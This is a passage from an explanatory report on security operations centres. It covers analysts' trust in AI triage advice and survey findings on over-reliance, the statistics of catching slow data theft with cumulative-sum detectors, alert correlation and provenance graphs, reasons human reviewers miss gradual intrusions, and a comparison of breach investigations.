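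A tool's first few answers may influence how much people trust it later. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants triaged simulated alerts with AI recommendations. Some accepted more of the advice and decided faster as the session went on. Others stayed suspicious after an early wrong recommendation and kept overriding the tool when it was right.

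This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The description of its methods omits the number of participants, and some were not professional analysts. Everyone saw the same alerts and recommendations in the same order, so there was no comparison group that did not encounter an early error. Participants who were sceptical from the start may also have noticed the error more often. Manzey and colleagues' second space-capsule experiment is better evidence that a failure makes people check more, because it varied early failures.

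### What practitioners report about their own checking

Security staff say AI has given them more to check. ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) reports on a survey of 856 security professionals who use AI at work. Over the past year, 65% had spent more time deciding when to trust or act on AI's recommendations, and 63% had spent more time reviewing its output. The survey also found that 62% rated over-reliance as a high concern if security systems become more autonomous.

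This does not rule out complacency, because someone who uses AI for twice as many tasks can spend more time checking in total while checking each answer less. The survey also found that employers sometimes make proper checking difficult. Of the respondents, 24% said their organisations often or very often expected them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the system had produced it, and another 40% said this happened sometimes. An analyst in that position may accept a wrong verdict even without a tendency to over-trust AI.

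Reports of AI errors have also become more common. In Bromiley's *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (2026), which covers 536 security and IT staff, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. About two thirds said that an AI tool had misled their team at least once in the past 12 months, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. The SANS Institute, the training organisation that ran the survey, would need to follow the same teams in a third survey to show whether the tools had become worse or people had begun to use them more.

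Respondents can report only the errors they discovered. The 32% who said AI had never misled them may have had better tools, used them less or failed to notice the mistakes. Measuring recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught, could settle this, but Bromiley found that only 25% of respondents' organisations tracked it, while 45% tracked savings in time or cost. A triage tool that wrongly closes many alerts about real attacks could therefore look successful at most of these organisations.

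Many respondents were unwilling to leave decisions to AI. Only 37% expressed confidence in AI triaging alerts without human involvement, and 30% in AI confirming that a threat was real. These answers show general distrust of the tools, but they do not show what the same people do when the AI labels the hundredth alert of a shift benign. The survey's sponsors also include Microsoft, Google and several security companies (SANS Institute, 2026), and vendors have an interest in how the industry sees AI.

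For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners who had used large language models, from 17 organisations. One SOC manager described how checking might decline as people get used to a model that works well. They skip a review because that is easier, then skip more. Eventually, the manager said, the model makes more of the decisions and "we are not even noticing it".

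This account closely matches the learning loop that psychologists found in other work, but Thurner and colleagues classify it as something the manager anticipated rather than something that had happened in the manager's SOC. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. The researchers acknowledge that people might exaggerate how carefully they check, so others may also have skipped verification without saying so.

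Almost all interviewees gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, mainly because it could cause them to miss attacks. The researchers had included it in a list of five risks to rate, which may have made it seem more important. Interviewees attributed over-reliance to causes including inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion, explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong, and feeling less responsible for a decision shared with a machine. These are their own explanations, and the interviews cannot show how much each cause contributes.

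In Bono's results, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than other analysts did. He attributes this to junior staff spending more of their working day on reported phishing. Recent practice at a particular task may matter more than years in the profession. However, the figure covers emails in general, so it does not show that junior analysts were better at rejecting the agent's mistakes.

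Interviewees also described errors that models made because they lacked local knowledge. The same SOC manager said that a model kept flagging nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft. Most interviewees preferred such false positives to missed attacks and wanted people to make the final decision. Models would then miss fewer attacks, but analysts would get more false alarms and have more reason to ignore real ones.

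Analysts may also dislike reviewing AI verdicts. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about how they wanted to divide work with automation at two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred tasks to be done entirely by people or fully automated, and showed little interest in anything between. The survey measured preferences rather than mistakes, so it does not show that shared work is less accurate. But most proposals for human oversight of AI triage require analysts to check the AI's answers, and analysts with these preferences may put little effort into doing so.

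## Why gradual intrusions stay below alert thresholds

In the experiments on phishing and intrusion alerts, people always had a message or an alert to judge. Some intrusions never give an analyst that chance. In a gradual intrusion, each step looks too small or ordinary to cross an alert threshold, although the steps together may do as much damage as a conspicuous break-in. The theft of a customer database, for example, could stay below the threshold in three ways:

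- *Activity spread over time.* The thief copies a little each night, and no single night's total stands out.
- *Activity spread over accounts or machines.* Many stolen accounts each copy a small part, and no single account stands out.
- *Slow change that the baseline absorbs.* The baseline is the record of normal activity against which a detector measures deviation. If the detector keeps updating it while the copying slowly increases, the higher level becomes part of what counts as normal.

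One intrusion can combine all three, but each requires the detector to do something different: add up evidence across days, add it up across accounts, or keep a baseline that recent activity cannot change.

### What a daily limit throws away

Suppose a detector measures how much data an account sends out of the network each day. The account averages 500 megabytes, with a standard deviation of 100. The detector raises an alert when a day's total is more than three standard deviations from the average, that is, above 800 or below 200. An intruder then starts copying files, and the average rises to 600.

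On any given day, d′ is only 1, and the new level has about a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit. The detector tests each day separately, so the chance is no higher on the fortieth day than on the first. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, gives an average wait of about 44 days for an alert.

Forty days of mostly above-average figures are much stronger evidence than one such day. If a detector adds up the deviations over n days, a rise of δ standard deviations contributes n × δ to the total, while the random variation in the total grows only with the square root of n. Discrimination therefore improves with time:

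d′ = δ × √n

For a rise of one standard deviation, d′ reaches 3 after nine days. Halving the rise quadruples the time, so a rise of half a standard deviation takes 36 days and a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation takes 144.

### The cumulative sum

A detector cannot simply keep a running total, because even a harmless account's total wanders further from zero as time passes. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, explains how the cumulative-sum method, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, deals with this:

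S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h

Here x(t) is the day's figure, measured in standard deviations above the normal average, and h is the alert threshold. Subtracting k each day pulls the sum back towards zero while activity is normal. Defenders usually set k to half the rise they want to catch. The floor at zero keeps a quiet month from making the sum negative, which would offset a later rise.

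With k = 0.5 and h = 5, ten days of invented figures for the account give this result. The intrusion starts on day 2.

| Day | Megabytes sent | x(t) | Calculation | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | −0.6 | 0 − 0.6 − 0.5, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | 640 | 1.4 | 0 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 530 | 0.3 | 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 690 | 1.9 | 0.7 + 1.9 − 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.8 | 2.1 + 0.8 − 0.5 | 2.4 |
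| 6 | 460 | −0.4 | 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 720 | 2.2 | 1.5 + 2.2 − 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 610 | 1.1 | 3.2 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 570 | 0.7 | 3.8 + 0.7 − 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 660 | 1.6 | 4.0 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 5.1 (alarm) |

No day came near the 800-megabyte limit, but the sum crossed its threshold on the ninth day of the intrusion. An investigator could also use the sum to decide roughly how far back to search. Bourazas estimates that the change started on the first day after the sum was last at zero, which here is day 2.

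The textbook chapter gives the average number of days until an alarm for both methods:

| Lasting change in the average | Daily three-sigma limit | Cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects small changes much sooner and raises fewer false alarms. The daily limit is slightly quicker to detect a large jump, so quality engineers often run both.

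### False alarms across a whole network

Even if each account produces a false alarm only once a year or so, 10,000 accounts would produce about 27 a day under the daily limit and about 21 under the cumulative sum, with only one measurement per account.

These figures include alarms for falls as well as rises, whereas the formula above looks only for rises. *XCHART Statement*, a 1999 manual page for the statistics software SAS, shows that this one-sided version gives a false alarm every 931 days, or about 11 a day across the network. The average delay in catching a rise of one standard deviation is still 10.4 days. The same manual page shows what changing h would do:

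| h | False alarms a day across 10,000 accounts | Average delay for a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 8.4 days |
| 5 | 11 | 10.4 days |
| 6 | 4 | 12.4 days |

Waiting two more days removes almost two thirds of the false alarms. Matching the four false alarms a day in the last row with a one-sided daily limit would add far more delay. The limit would have to be about 3.36 standard deviations above the average, and the average delay would be about 109 days.

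A security operations centre can also make the sum more sensitive for a while by starting it at h/2 instead of zero. The textbook chapter describes this for factories that have restarted a machine and are not sure the repair worked, which is similar to the position of a centre that has just removed an intruder. If the problem is still there, the average delay falls from 10.4 to 6.4 days, while the interval between false alarms shortens only from 465 to 430 days.

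### How real logs break the assumptions

All these figures assume that daily values are independent, follow a bell curve, and have a known average and standard deviation, but all three assumptions are usually false for real logs.

Busy days tend to follow busy days, which makes a cumulative sum raise more false alarms. Bourazas applies one designed to give a false alarm every 200 days to data in which half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, and it gives one every 38 days instead. Across 10,000 accounts, that is an increase from 50 false alarms a day to about 263.

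The standard remedy is to forecast each day's value from the previous ones and add up only the forecasting errors. This restores the false alarm rate, but it also hides part of a lasting rise, because the forecasts soon include that part. With the same carry-over, a rise of one standard deviation in the data becomes about 0.58 standard deviations in the errors. The average delay at k = 0.5 and h = 5 then grows from 10 days to about 28, by an approximation that Bourazas gives.

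Extreme values are also much more common in logs than a bell curve predicts. If the account's owner sends a customer a large video one day and that day's total reaches 1,100 megabytes, x is 6. That single day raises the sum from 0 to 5.5, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

A less obvious problem is that the cumulative sum is as sensitive to small, lasting errors in the estimated average as it is to small, lasting changes in behavior. If the estimate is half a standard deviation too low, a harmless account looks like one with a lasting rise, and the cumulative sum raises a false alarm about every 38 days. If this happens to one in ten of the 10,000 accounts, those 1,000 accounts alone will set off about 26 false alarms a day.

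The delays in the tables are therefore best-case figures. The comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the delays themselves, because many days provide more evidence than one, even when the days are not fully independent.

### Why looking back further has a price

If d′ keeps growing with time, a detector with a long enough memory should eventually find very small rises. Tuning it for them makes it slower to find larger ones. Suppose a defender accepts one false alarm per account every 1,000 days. Bourazas' tables and approximation give these average delays:

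| Tuned to find a rise of | Delay for a rise of 0.25 standard deviations | Delay for a rise of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation (k = 0.5) | 148 days | 10 days |
| 0.2 standard deviations (k = 0.1) | 84 days | 17 days |

Even the detector tuned for small rises takes almost three months to detect a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation, and the intruder may have finished by then.

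The cumulative sum needs little memory because it stores one number for each measurement. Memory becomes a problem when a detector has to work out how particular events relate to one another, because it must then keep the events or at least a summary of them.

Legitimate behaviour also changes over long periods. If 2% of the 10,000 account holders take on heavier work each month, about seven accounts a day will begin a lasting rise in activity, and an alert for each would be correct. Better statistics cannot remove these alerts, because the activity really has changed, so someone has to find out why.

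### When the baseline follows the intruder

Many detectors avoid such alerts by using an adaptive baseline. In a simple version, each day's baseline is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the day's activity. After an employee changes jobs, the alerts fade within a few weeks, but evidence of an intrusion fades in the same way.

In the earlier example of a rise of one standard deviation, the baseline adapts to the account's new activity, and the gap between them shrinks by a tenth every day. After a week, the gap is smaller than the 0.5 that the cumulative sum subtracts each day. Ignoring random variation, the sum peaks at about 1.7 and then falls. With a fixed baseline, it would have crossed the threshold of 5 in about ten days.

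A slow climb can go much further. If activity grows by 0.1 standard deviations a day, this baseline trails it by ten days' growth, so activity settles at one standard deviation above the baseline. After 100 days, activity is ten standard deviations above its starting point, yet a daily three-sigma limit would flag only about 2% of days. A cumulative sum of the gaps would probably catch this climb because the gap persists, but slower growth would leave a smaller gap that is harder to detect.

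The same kind of weighted average can also detect a slow rise if it is compared with a fixed normal level. In the textbook chapter, a detector that does this catches a rise of one standard deviation in about ten days, as quickly as the cumulative sum. If the detector instead uses the average itself as the normal level, the averaging hides the slow rise.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, pointed out that a detector that learns what is normal from training data gives adversaries a reason to manipulate that data, so that the detector misses their later attacks. They evaluated ways of contaminating a detector based on principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements by a few patterns in which they vary together, and developed a defence for it. The work is too old and specific to show how easily anyone could mislead a current product, but learning from unverified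 data is a problem for other detectors too.

An intruder can contaminate a detector's baseline without meaning to. If an organisation installs a detector after an unnoticed break-in, the detector learns the intruder's activity as normal from the first day.

Updating a baseline more slowly makes it harder to shift but also prolongs the alerts after every legitimate change. A SOC could also keep a fixed baseline from a period it has reviewed, but it would then have to investigate the seven legitimate changes a day, the work the adaptive baseline was meant to save.

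### Adding up evidence across accounts

The square-root rule applies across accounts as well as days. If 100 accounts each send 0.3 standard deviations more than usual, none looks odd alone, but their combined total has a d′ of 0.3 × √100 = 3 on the first day.

The detector has to add up the right accounts, though. If those 100 are among 10,000 and it adds up all 10,000, d′ falls to 0.3. The detector can group one account's days by the account's name, but to group the accounts one intruder controls, it needs a link between them, such as a shared network address or the same unfamiliar program.

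Harmless activity also rises and falls together across accounts, for instance at the end of a financial quarter. A correlation of only 0.05 between accounts reduces d′ for the right group of 100 accounts from 3 to about 1.2.

Alert correlation looks for links among alerts. Ndichu and colleagues note that each alert in a multi-stage attack may be unremarkable, but that analysts can see the attack in how the alerts relate in time and cause. According to *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025), some sequences of alerts are distinctive enough for a SOC to write a rule that combines several low-severity alerts into one of higher severity. A simpler method groups alerts that arrive within a set interval and needs no advance description of the attack. The paper's own method links alerts within a single phase of an attack, so it does not try to follow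 an intrusion from beginning to end.

Correlation can recover alerts that a severity filter has set aside, like the lower-severity malware detections in Sophos' infostealer case, but it cannot link steps that raised no alert. *DeepChronos* (2026) criticises earlier systems on this ground, because they analyse an attack's progress only after detection and so cannot revise how the detector classified the underlying events. Its alternative applies knowledge of how attacks progress to each detection decision, using network traffic records.

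The paper's claim that this knowledge constrains decisions "with complete trustworthiness" is too strong. Heinzl and Nissl (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of how detectors reason about time, that formal reasoning guarantees only that a conclusion follows from the input. The input may still be false or incomplete.

Correlation software also can't wait indefinitely for further steps. *S-DAPT-2026* (2026), which presents a synthetic data set of long-running attacks, describes a system that raises its most complete alert only if it finds every stage of an attack within a preset time window. If it finds just two or three linked stages, it raises a lesser alert. An intrusion that outlasts the window may therefore look like a partial attack or several unrelated events.

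*A Unified Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Alert Correlation* (2026) reports good results in linking multi-stage attacks in an environment where real attacks took place. The framework's developers have not yet evaluated how well it scales on the more limited computers of smaller companies. Good results on multi-stage attacks are also weak evidence that a system can link the stages of an intrusion that lasts for months, unless the test includes the long gaps between stages and the harmless activity during them.

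### Linking events by cause

Another approach links events by cause, however far apart they are in time. *PIDSMaker* (2026) describes a provenance graph as a record whose points are processes, files and network connections, and whose lines are actions such as reading or writing. Suppose a program that arrived by email writes a file in March, and in May another program reads the file and connects to an outside server. The graph links these events through the file, while a daily count would treat them as two ordinary events two months apart.

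The graph has to be complete enough to contain that connection, and in working organisations it can grow to millions of points and lines. Long-running processes make it larger and harder to interpret. A file server that runs for months may read and write many thousands of files, so almost anything it does later could depend on almost anything it did before. Researchers call this dependence explosion. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes several responses, including a system called Unicorn that keeps a compact running summary of the graph. The summary saves memory by discarding detail, some of which an investigator may later need.

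Heinzl and Nissl point out that many detectors still cut the stream of events into time windows, so evidence from an intrusion that lasts for weeks falls into different windows. They also warn that different machines' clocks disagree. Two timestamps prove which event came first only if they differ by more than the combined error of both clocks. In a 2007 study they cite, only about 74% of some 8,000 web servers were within ten seconds of a reference clock.

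Clock errors of seconds will rarely change the apparent order of steps that are days apart, so missing records probably matter more for gradual intrusions. Heinzl and Nissl checked the assumptions of 38 papers on provenance-based detectors, and 28 either assumed the recorded evidence was trustworthy or excluded tampering from consideration. None explained which of its conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged.

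Published accuracy figures for these systems also need caution. Ndichu and colleagues found that most tests of the machine-learning models that correlate events in such graphs use data in the style of DARPA's Transparent Computing programme, a US defence research project. Only a minority of papers report the delay, the memory required or the analysts' time saved under a realistic workload. These factors determine how far back a SOC can look for a gradual intrusion. Heinzl and Nissl add that re-evaluations under more realistic conditions showed that benchmark results had overstated how well learned detectors work.

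Provenance graphs are still a promising way to detect gradual intrusions, because they keep the connections between events, which separate daily totals lose. Published evidence shows that they can find staged attacks in recorded data. There is much weaker evidence that they would find a months-long intrusion in a large organisation at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

### When there is no difference to measure

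More data cannot help if a measurement comes out the same for an intruder as for a legitimate user. Bourazas' general form of the cumulative sum makes this clear:

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + ln(f1(x) / f0(x)))

Here f0(x) is the probability of the observed value x under legitimate use, and f1(x) is its probability during an intrusion. If the two are equal for every value, the ratio is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the sum stays at zero however long the detector runs. Lowering the threshold would flag legitimate users as often as intruders.

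Intruders who use an organisation's own tools come close to this case. Heinzl and Nissl give the example of PowerShell, a Windows program for running administrative commands. Its misuse produces provenance graphs that closely resemble those of ordinary administration. Any remaining difference can still add up over time, but by the square-root rule, a difference one tenth as large takes 100 times as long to detect.

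An intrusion that stays below the alert threshold on one measurement may still be detectable on another. Suppose a customer support agent opens about 40 customer records a day, and a thief using the agent's account opens the same number at the same hours. Counting records won't distinguish the thief from the agent. But if the agent opens only records with a pending support request and the thief does not, comparing the records with the requests could expose the thief on the first day.

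## Why human review often misses gradual intrusions

Analysts in a SOC are rarely an independent check on the detector, although an organisation may count on them to notice gradual intrusions that it knows the detector can miss. They mostly see what the detector has selected, often with a label attached, and they may find the same attacks hard to recognise.

### When a second check adds little

If a detector misses 20% of attacks, the share that also gets past the analysts depends on what the analysts see. The 17% and 46% miss rates in the table come from Bono's phishing trial, so the table is illustrative and doesn't measure any SOC's performance.

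| What reviewers see of the attacks the detector missed | Share of those that reviewers miss | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Every event, with no verdict | 17% | 0.20 × 0.17 = 3.4% |
| Every event, with a benign verdict | 46% | 0.20 × 0.46 = 9.2% |
| None of the events | 100% | 0.20 × 1 = 20% |

Multiplying the two miss rates to get 3.4% assumes the case in the first row. The last row describes a gradual intrusion whose steps raise no alert much more accurately.

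A SOC can also fall between the cases in the table's rows. If analysts see one in ten of the missed attacks, each with a benign verdict, 18.9% of all attacks get through. Removing any bias towards the verdict would lower that to 18.3%, a reduction of about six attacks per thousand. Showing analysts two in ten of the missed attacks, with their bias unchanged, would give a reduction of about eleven. Automation bias does the most harm when people can see the evidence, which they often can't do in a gradual intrusion.

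Even the 3.4% is optimistic, because it assumes that the attacks a detector misses are no harder for people than other attacks. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out what happens without that assumption, for specialists who read breast X-rays with the help of software. If neither the machine nor the person influences the other, the chance that both miss a case is

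P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the two tend to miss the same cases. Here is an invented example for a SOC in which analysts see every event and no verdicts:

| Type of attack | Share of attacks | Detector misses | Analysts miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 80% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Gradual | 20% | 80% | 65% | 52% |
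| All | 100% | 20% | 17% | 10.6% |

The average miss rates are still 20% and 17%, but three times as many attacks get past both the software and the reviewer. The covariance accounts for the extra 7.2 percentage points. No reviewer has deferred to the software; gradual attacks are hard for both to detect.

The benefit of improving a detector also depends on which attacks it gets better at catching. If its developers cut its misses on conspicuous attacks from 5% to 0.5%, its overall miss rate falls from 20% to 16.4%, but the share of attacks that both the detector and the reviewer miss falls only from 10.6% to 10.4%. The same overall improvement made on gradual attacks would lower that share to 8.3%. Strigini and colleagues found a similar pattern using made-up but realistic screening figures. A tenfold cut in the software's misses on easy cases lowered the final miss rate from 18.9% to 18.7%,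 while a tenfold cut on the rarer difficult cases lowered it to 17.1%.

Some cases are hard for both the tool and the reviewer, and the tool can also influence how the reviewer works. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that people may search the raw data less thoroughly when they have a tool, or may want stronger evidence before acting without a prompt from it. For example, a specialist who would have recalled a patient over a moderately suspicious area may wait to see whether the software marks it. An analyst who notices slightly odd transfers could likewise wait for the detector.

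Strigini and colleagues note that overall failure rates can't separate this influence from shared difficulty. Hiding the verdicts would reduce only the influence.

### How the evidence comes apart

Some steps in a gradual intrusion do raise alerts, so analysts may handle several of them without realizing they belong to the same intrusion. Analysts can lose evidence at six points, some of which are better supported than others.

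| Where evidence is lost | What the next analyst lacks | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | The step itself, unless someone searches the logs | Follows from how detectors work |
| Low severity label | An alert that nobody opened | One vendor's figures |
| Alerts handled one at a time | The link between steps | Observation of analysts and experiments with teams |
| Closed tickets | The doubts behind the decision | Inference |
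| Shift changes | Whatever the last analyst half noticed | Inference |
| No news of misses | A reason to look again | Inference from experiments on other tasks |

*Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026) summarises Intezer's analysis of more than 25 million alerts. Nearly 1% of confirmed incidents had started as alerts labelled low severity or informational. Among such alerts from endpoints (laptops, servers and similar machines), 1.9% were real incidents. Intezer sells AI software that investigates every alert, so it profits if customers worry about the ones they ignore.

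The first figure is a share of incidents, and the second is a share of alerts. The first suggests that severity labels work fairly well, since it implies that about 99% of incidents started with a higher label. Schonberg also estimates that an organisation with 450,000 alerts a year leaves about 50 real threats uninvestigated. That is compatible with the 1.9% only if no more than about 2,600 of the 450,000 are low-severity endpoint alerts. Intezer's own software did the investigating, and none of these figures separates gradual intrusions from other threats. They are a reason to sample low-severity alerts, but a poor estimate of how many attacks a SOC misses.

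### What junior analysts look at

There is better evidence on what happens once an analyst opens an alert. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) asked five junior analysts at a commercial SOC, all interns with about three months' experience, to think aloud while they worked. Each investigated 80 alerts in four sessions, for a total of 400 investigations of 200 different alerts. Of these alerts, 178 came from the SOC's normal work, and none of those needed escalating. The other 22 came from ten attacks whose network traffic the researchers had replayed into the SOC's sensors.

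The analysts considered the affected machine's behaviour in 97% of investigations but considered other alerts in only 48%, relying partly on memory when they did. They searched only once for how often the same alert had gone off before.

Each session of 20 alerts included all the alerts from one attack. About 24 times, an analyst investigated an alert from an attack they had already partly investigated (44 investigations of attack alerts, minus the first in each of 20 sessions). An analyst mentioned the connection only once. These alerts arrived in a single sitting, whereas those from a gradual intrusion may arrive weeks apart and go to different people.

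The analysts may have noticed the connection the other 23 times without saying so, and some did recognise malicious addresses from earlier investigations. The SOC also told them to escalate each alert separately, so they had no practical reason to group them. The study shows that a SOC can run its first review without asking anyone to connect alerts, and that the analysts in this SOC seldom mentioned connections aloud.

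The analysts also looked for quick reasons to dismiss an alert. One started investigating a scan alert by checking the connection log for a response, hoping to find none. In 24 investigations, an analyst dismissed an alert because the web server had answered "404", meaning the requested page did not exist. This is efficient, and Kersten and colleagues do not suggest that it caused errors. But these checks show only that one attempt failed. If the same source tries something else the next week, the earlier failure becomes relevant evidence after its ticket has been closed.

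A second experiment suggests that analysts neglected history partly because of their tools. Kersten and colleagues added a panel to the SOC's alert screen that prompted analysts to consider four kinds of information and let them fetch an alert's history with one click. Four other interns used it for 36 investigations and considered other alerts in 89% of them. The groups were tiny and worked about a year apart, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the comparison did not measure whether analysts caught more attacks.

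A longer alert history does not always make it clearer whether an attack is real. One intern saw that an alert had gone off 142 times and said this was a lot. The alert came from one of the replayed attacks, but a badly written rule could easily produce the same count.

### Five alerts and four closed tickets

Reviewers can miss strong evidence of an intrusion when nobody combines the alerts from an account. Suppose that an intruder controls one account in 2,000. Over ten weeks, an account sets off five different alerts, each six times as likely if an intruder is using the account as if its owner is. A different analyst handles each alert.

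After one alert, the chance that the account is stolen is only 0.3%, so each analyst who sees a single alert may reasonably close it, especially with a long queue. With all five alerts together and no other information, the odds are 6⁵ / 1,999, or nearly 4 to 1, a chance of about 80%.

The fifth analyst may also see that colleagues closed the first four. Those closures are evidence too, but their weight should depend on what the colleagues did. Suppose a check exposes a stolen account half the time.

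| How the fifth analyst treats the earlier tickets | Estimated chance that the account is stolen |
|---|---|
| Does not know about them | 0.3% |
| Takes each closure as proof that the account was safe | No more than 0.3% |
| Counts four independent checks | 20% |
| Counts one check, because all four analysts ran the same search | 66% |

A closed ticket should lower suspicion but not eliminate it. If four colleagues ran the same search, their reviews count as only one check, because their errors are dependent and all four would miss whatever the search missed.

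Real alerts can seldom be combined this simply. A single innocent cause, such as an employee changing jobs, could set off all five, which would make the combined evidence much weaker than the 80% figure suggests. But an analyst can consider that explanation only after seeing that the five alerts are related.

Talking to colleagues may not fix this. Laboratory teams asked to connect security incidents tended to discuss the ones most members already knew about, and were poor at finding links between incidents that only one member had seen. If one analyst had handled a piece of a gradual intrusion alone, such a team would probably not discuss it.

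An analyst's suspicion can also be lost at a shift change. The ticket may record that the analyst closed the alert but not that the login hour seemed odd, and by then the analyst has gone home. Nyre-Yu, of Sandia National Laboratories, studied how incident response experts work and found gaps in how new technology supports communication within changing teams. Those gaps make losses between shifts plausible, but the study did not measure them.

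Without feedback, the analysts who closed the five alerts have no reason to reopen them. Schonberg writes that detectors also do not improve after a missed threat if nobody investigates it. If nobody corrects mistaken closures, a triage model that learns from past closures, as Sophos' does, could come to miss the same attacks as the analysts who are supposed to catch its errors.

### Noticing slow change

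Analysts might miss a gradual change even when all the evidence is on one screen. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) showed people photographs in which one object appeared, disappeared or changed colour. For one group the change happened gradually over 12 seconds. Another group saw the original picture, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered picture. Both groups knew what kind of change to look for and had to click on it. The researchers also tested people on instant changes with no blank screen, and asked others to guess from a single picture what would change.

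| Changes located | Instant | Gradual | After a blank screen | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appeared or disappeared | 97% | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| Object changed colour | 92% | 31% | 41% | 20% |

The changes were easy to see when they happened at once, but when they were gradual, larger changes were no easier to find than smaller ones. Simons and colleagues explain that a sudden change attracts attention by itself, while a gradual one does not, so people see it only if they happen to look in the right place.

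People were slightly better at spotting colour changes after a blank screen than when they could watch the whole change, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people who watched the gradual change expected it to catch their eye, so they did not try to memorise the picture. One participant in a pilot study realised this and began studying the picture at the start, closing their eyes during the change, and then comparing the final version with what they remembered.

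An analyst who expects anything important to stand out on a dashboard could be making the same mistake, but this is an inference from experiments that lasted seconds and used photographs. An intrusion may last months and leave traces in text and numbers. An analyst who opens the dashboard once a day is also more like someone in the blank-screen group, who compared two views from memory, although that group still missed more than half of the colour changes. And a chart of the past three months shows a slow change as a slope, which the photographs could not do. Simons and Rensink have warned about common misconceptions over what change blindness can show.

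Industrial process monitoring seems a closer match, because a sensor can fail suddenly or drift over days. Operators would presumably take longer to notice the drift. The space-capsule experiments by Manzey and colleagues cannot confirm this, because an alarm announced every fault and participants only had to diagnose it. It is reasonable to expect people to be slower to notice a gradual intrusion than a sudden one of the same size, but these experiments did not test this on security analysts.

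### When people see what the rules do not

People can still help detect gradual intrusions because they can notice things that nobody has written a rule for, such as an unusually polite email from a curt colleague, or a weekly report run on a Tuesday instead of the usual Friday. When researchers interviewed experienced SOC analysts to improve the detection of sophisticated attacks, the analysts described general signs of malicious software in web, firewall and domain-name records, which the researchers could add to the features that existing detection tools used.

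If people are strong where the detector is weak, fewer attacks get past both. The detector in the earlier example misses 5% of conspicuous attacks and 80% of gradual ones. If the analysts instead miss 20% of conspicuous attacks and only 5% of gradual ones, their average miss rate is still 17%, but only 1.6% of attacks get past both. That is less than half the rate expected if their errors were independent, and far below the 10.6% when both were weak on gradual attacks.

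The interviews don't show that analysts reach such rates. Describing a warning sign is easier than spotting it among millions of records. Once analysts have described a sign, developers can build it into a detector, so analysts keep an advantage only in what they haven't yet described.

Analysts can use that advantage only if they see the activity. When a step raises no alert, they need time to search the logs without a ticket to justify the search. They also need information the detector lacks, such as whether the account's owner is on holiday.

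Analysts must also know what is normal for the organisation, which takes time to learn. Within three months, Kersten's interns had learnt which alerts were common, and one described an attempt to guess passwords as something that "happens quite often". That knowledge helps an analyst clear a queue, but recognising when a common alert is out of place requires familiarity with the people and systems behind it. An analyst who spends every shift closing tickets has little chance to gain that familiarity.

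## What breach investigations show

Breach investigators can often establish whether evidence of the intrusion existed, whether a detector raised an alert and what people did about it. These findings rule out some explanations even when they cannot confirm one. Investigators seldom learn why someone closed an alert, and they have no control group, unlike experimenters, who can plant a mistake in a tool's output and count how many people catch it.

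Four reports give enough detail to try this. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the majority staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee, covers the theft of payment-card data from Target, an American retailer. Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), commissioned PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) after criminals encrypted its files and demanded a ransom. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, covers the theft of email from Microsoft's cloud service. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, describes a group of very long intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back in.

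| Case | Did data exist? | Did an alert fire? | Did a person see it? | What did people do? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 2013 | Yes | Yes, from two products | Yes, by later accounts | Escalated an alert, then left it | Distrust or overload |
| HSE, 2021 | Yes | Yes, six weeks before the encryption | Apparently only in the last two days | Scanned and restarted servers | Lack of capacity and expertise |
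| Hospital C, in the same attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Asked a security provider, which called the risk low | Possible over-trust |
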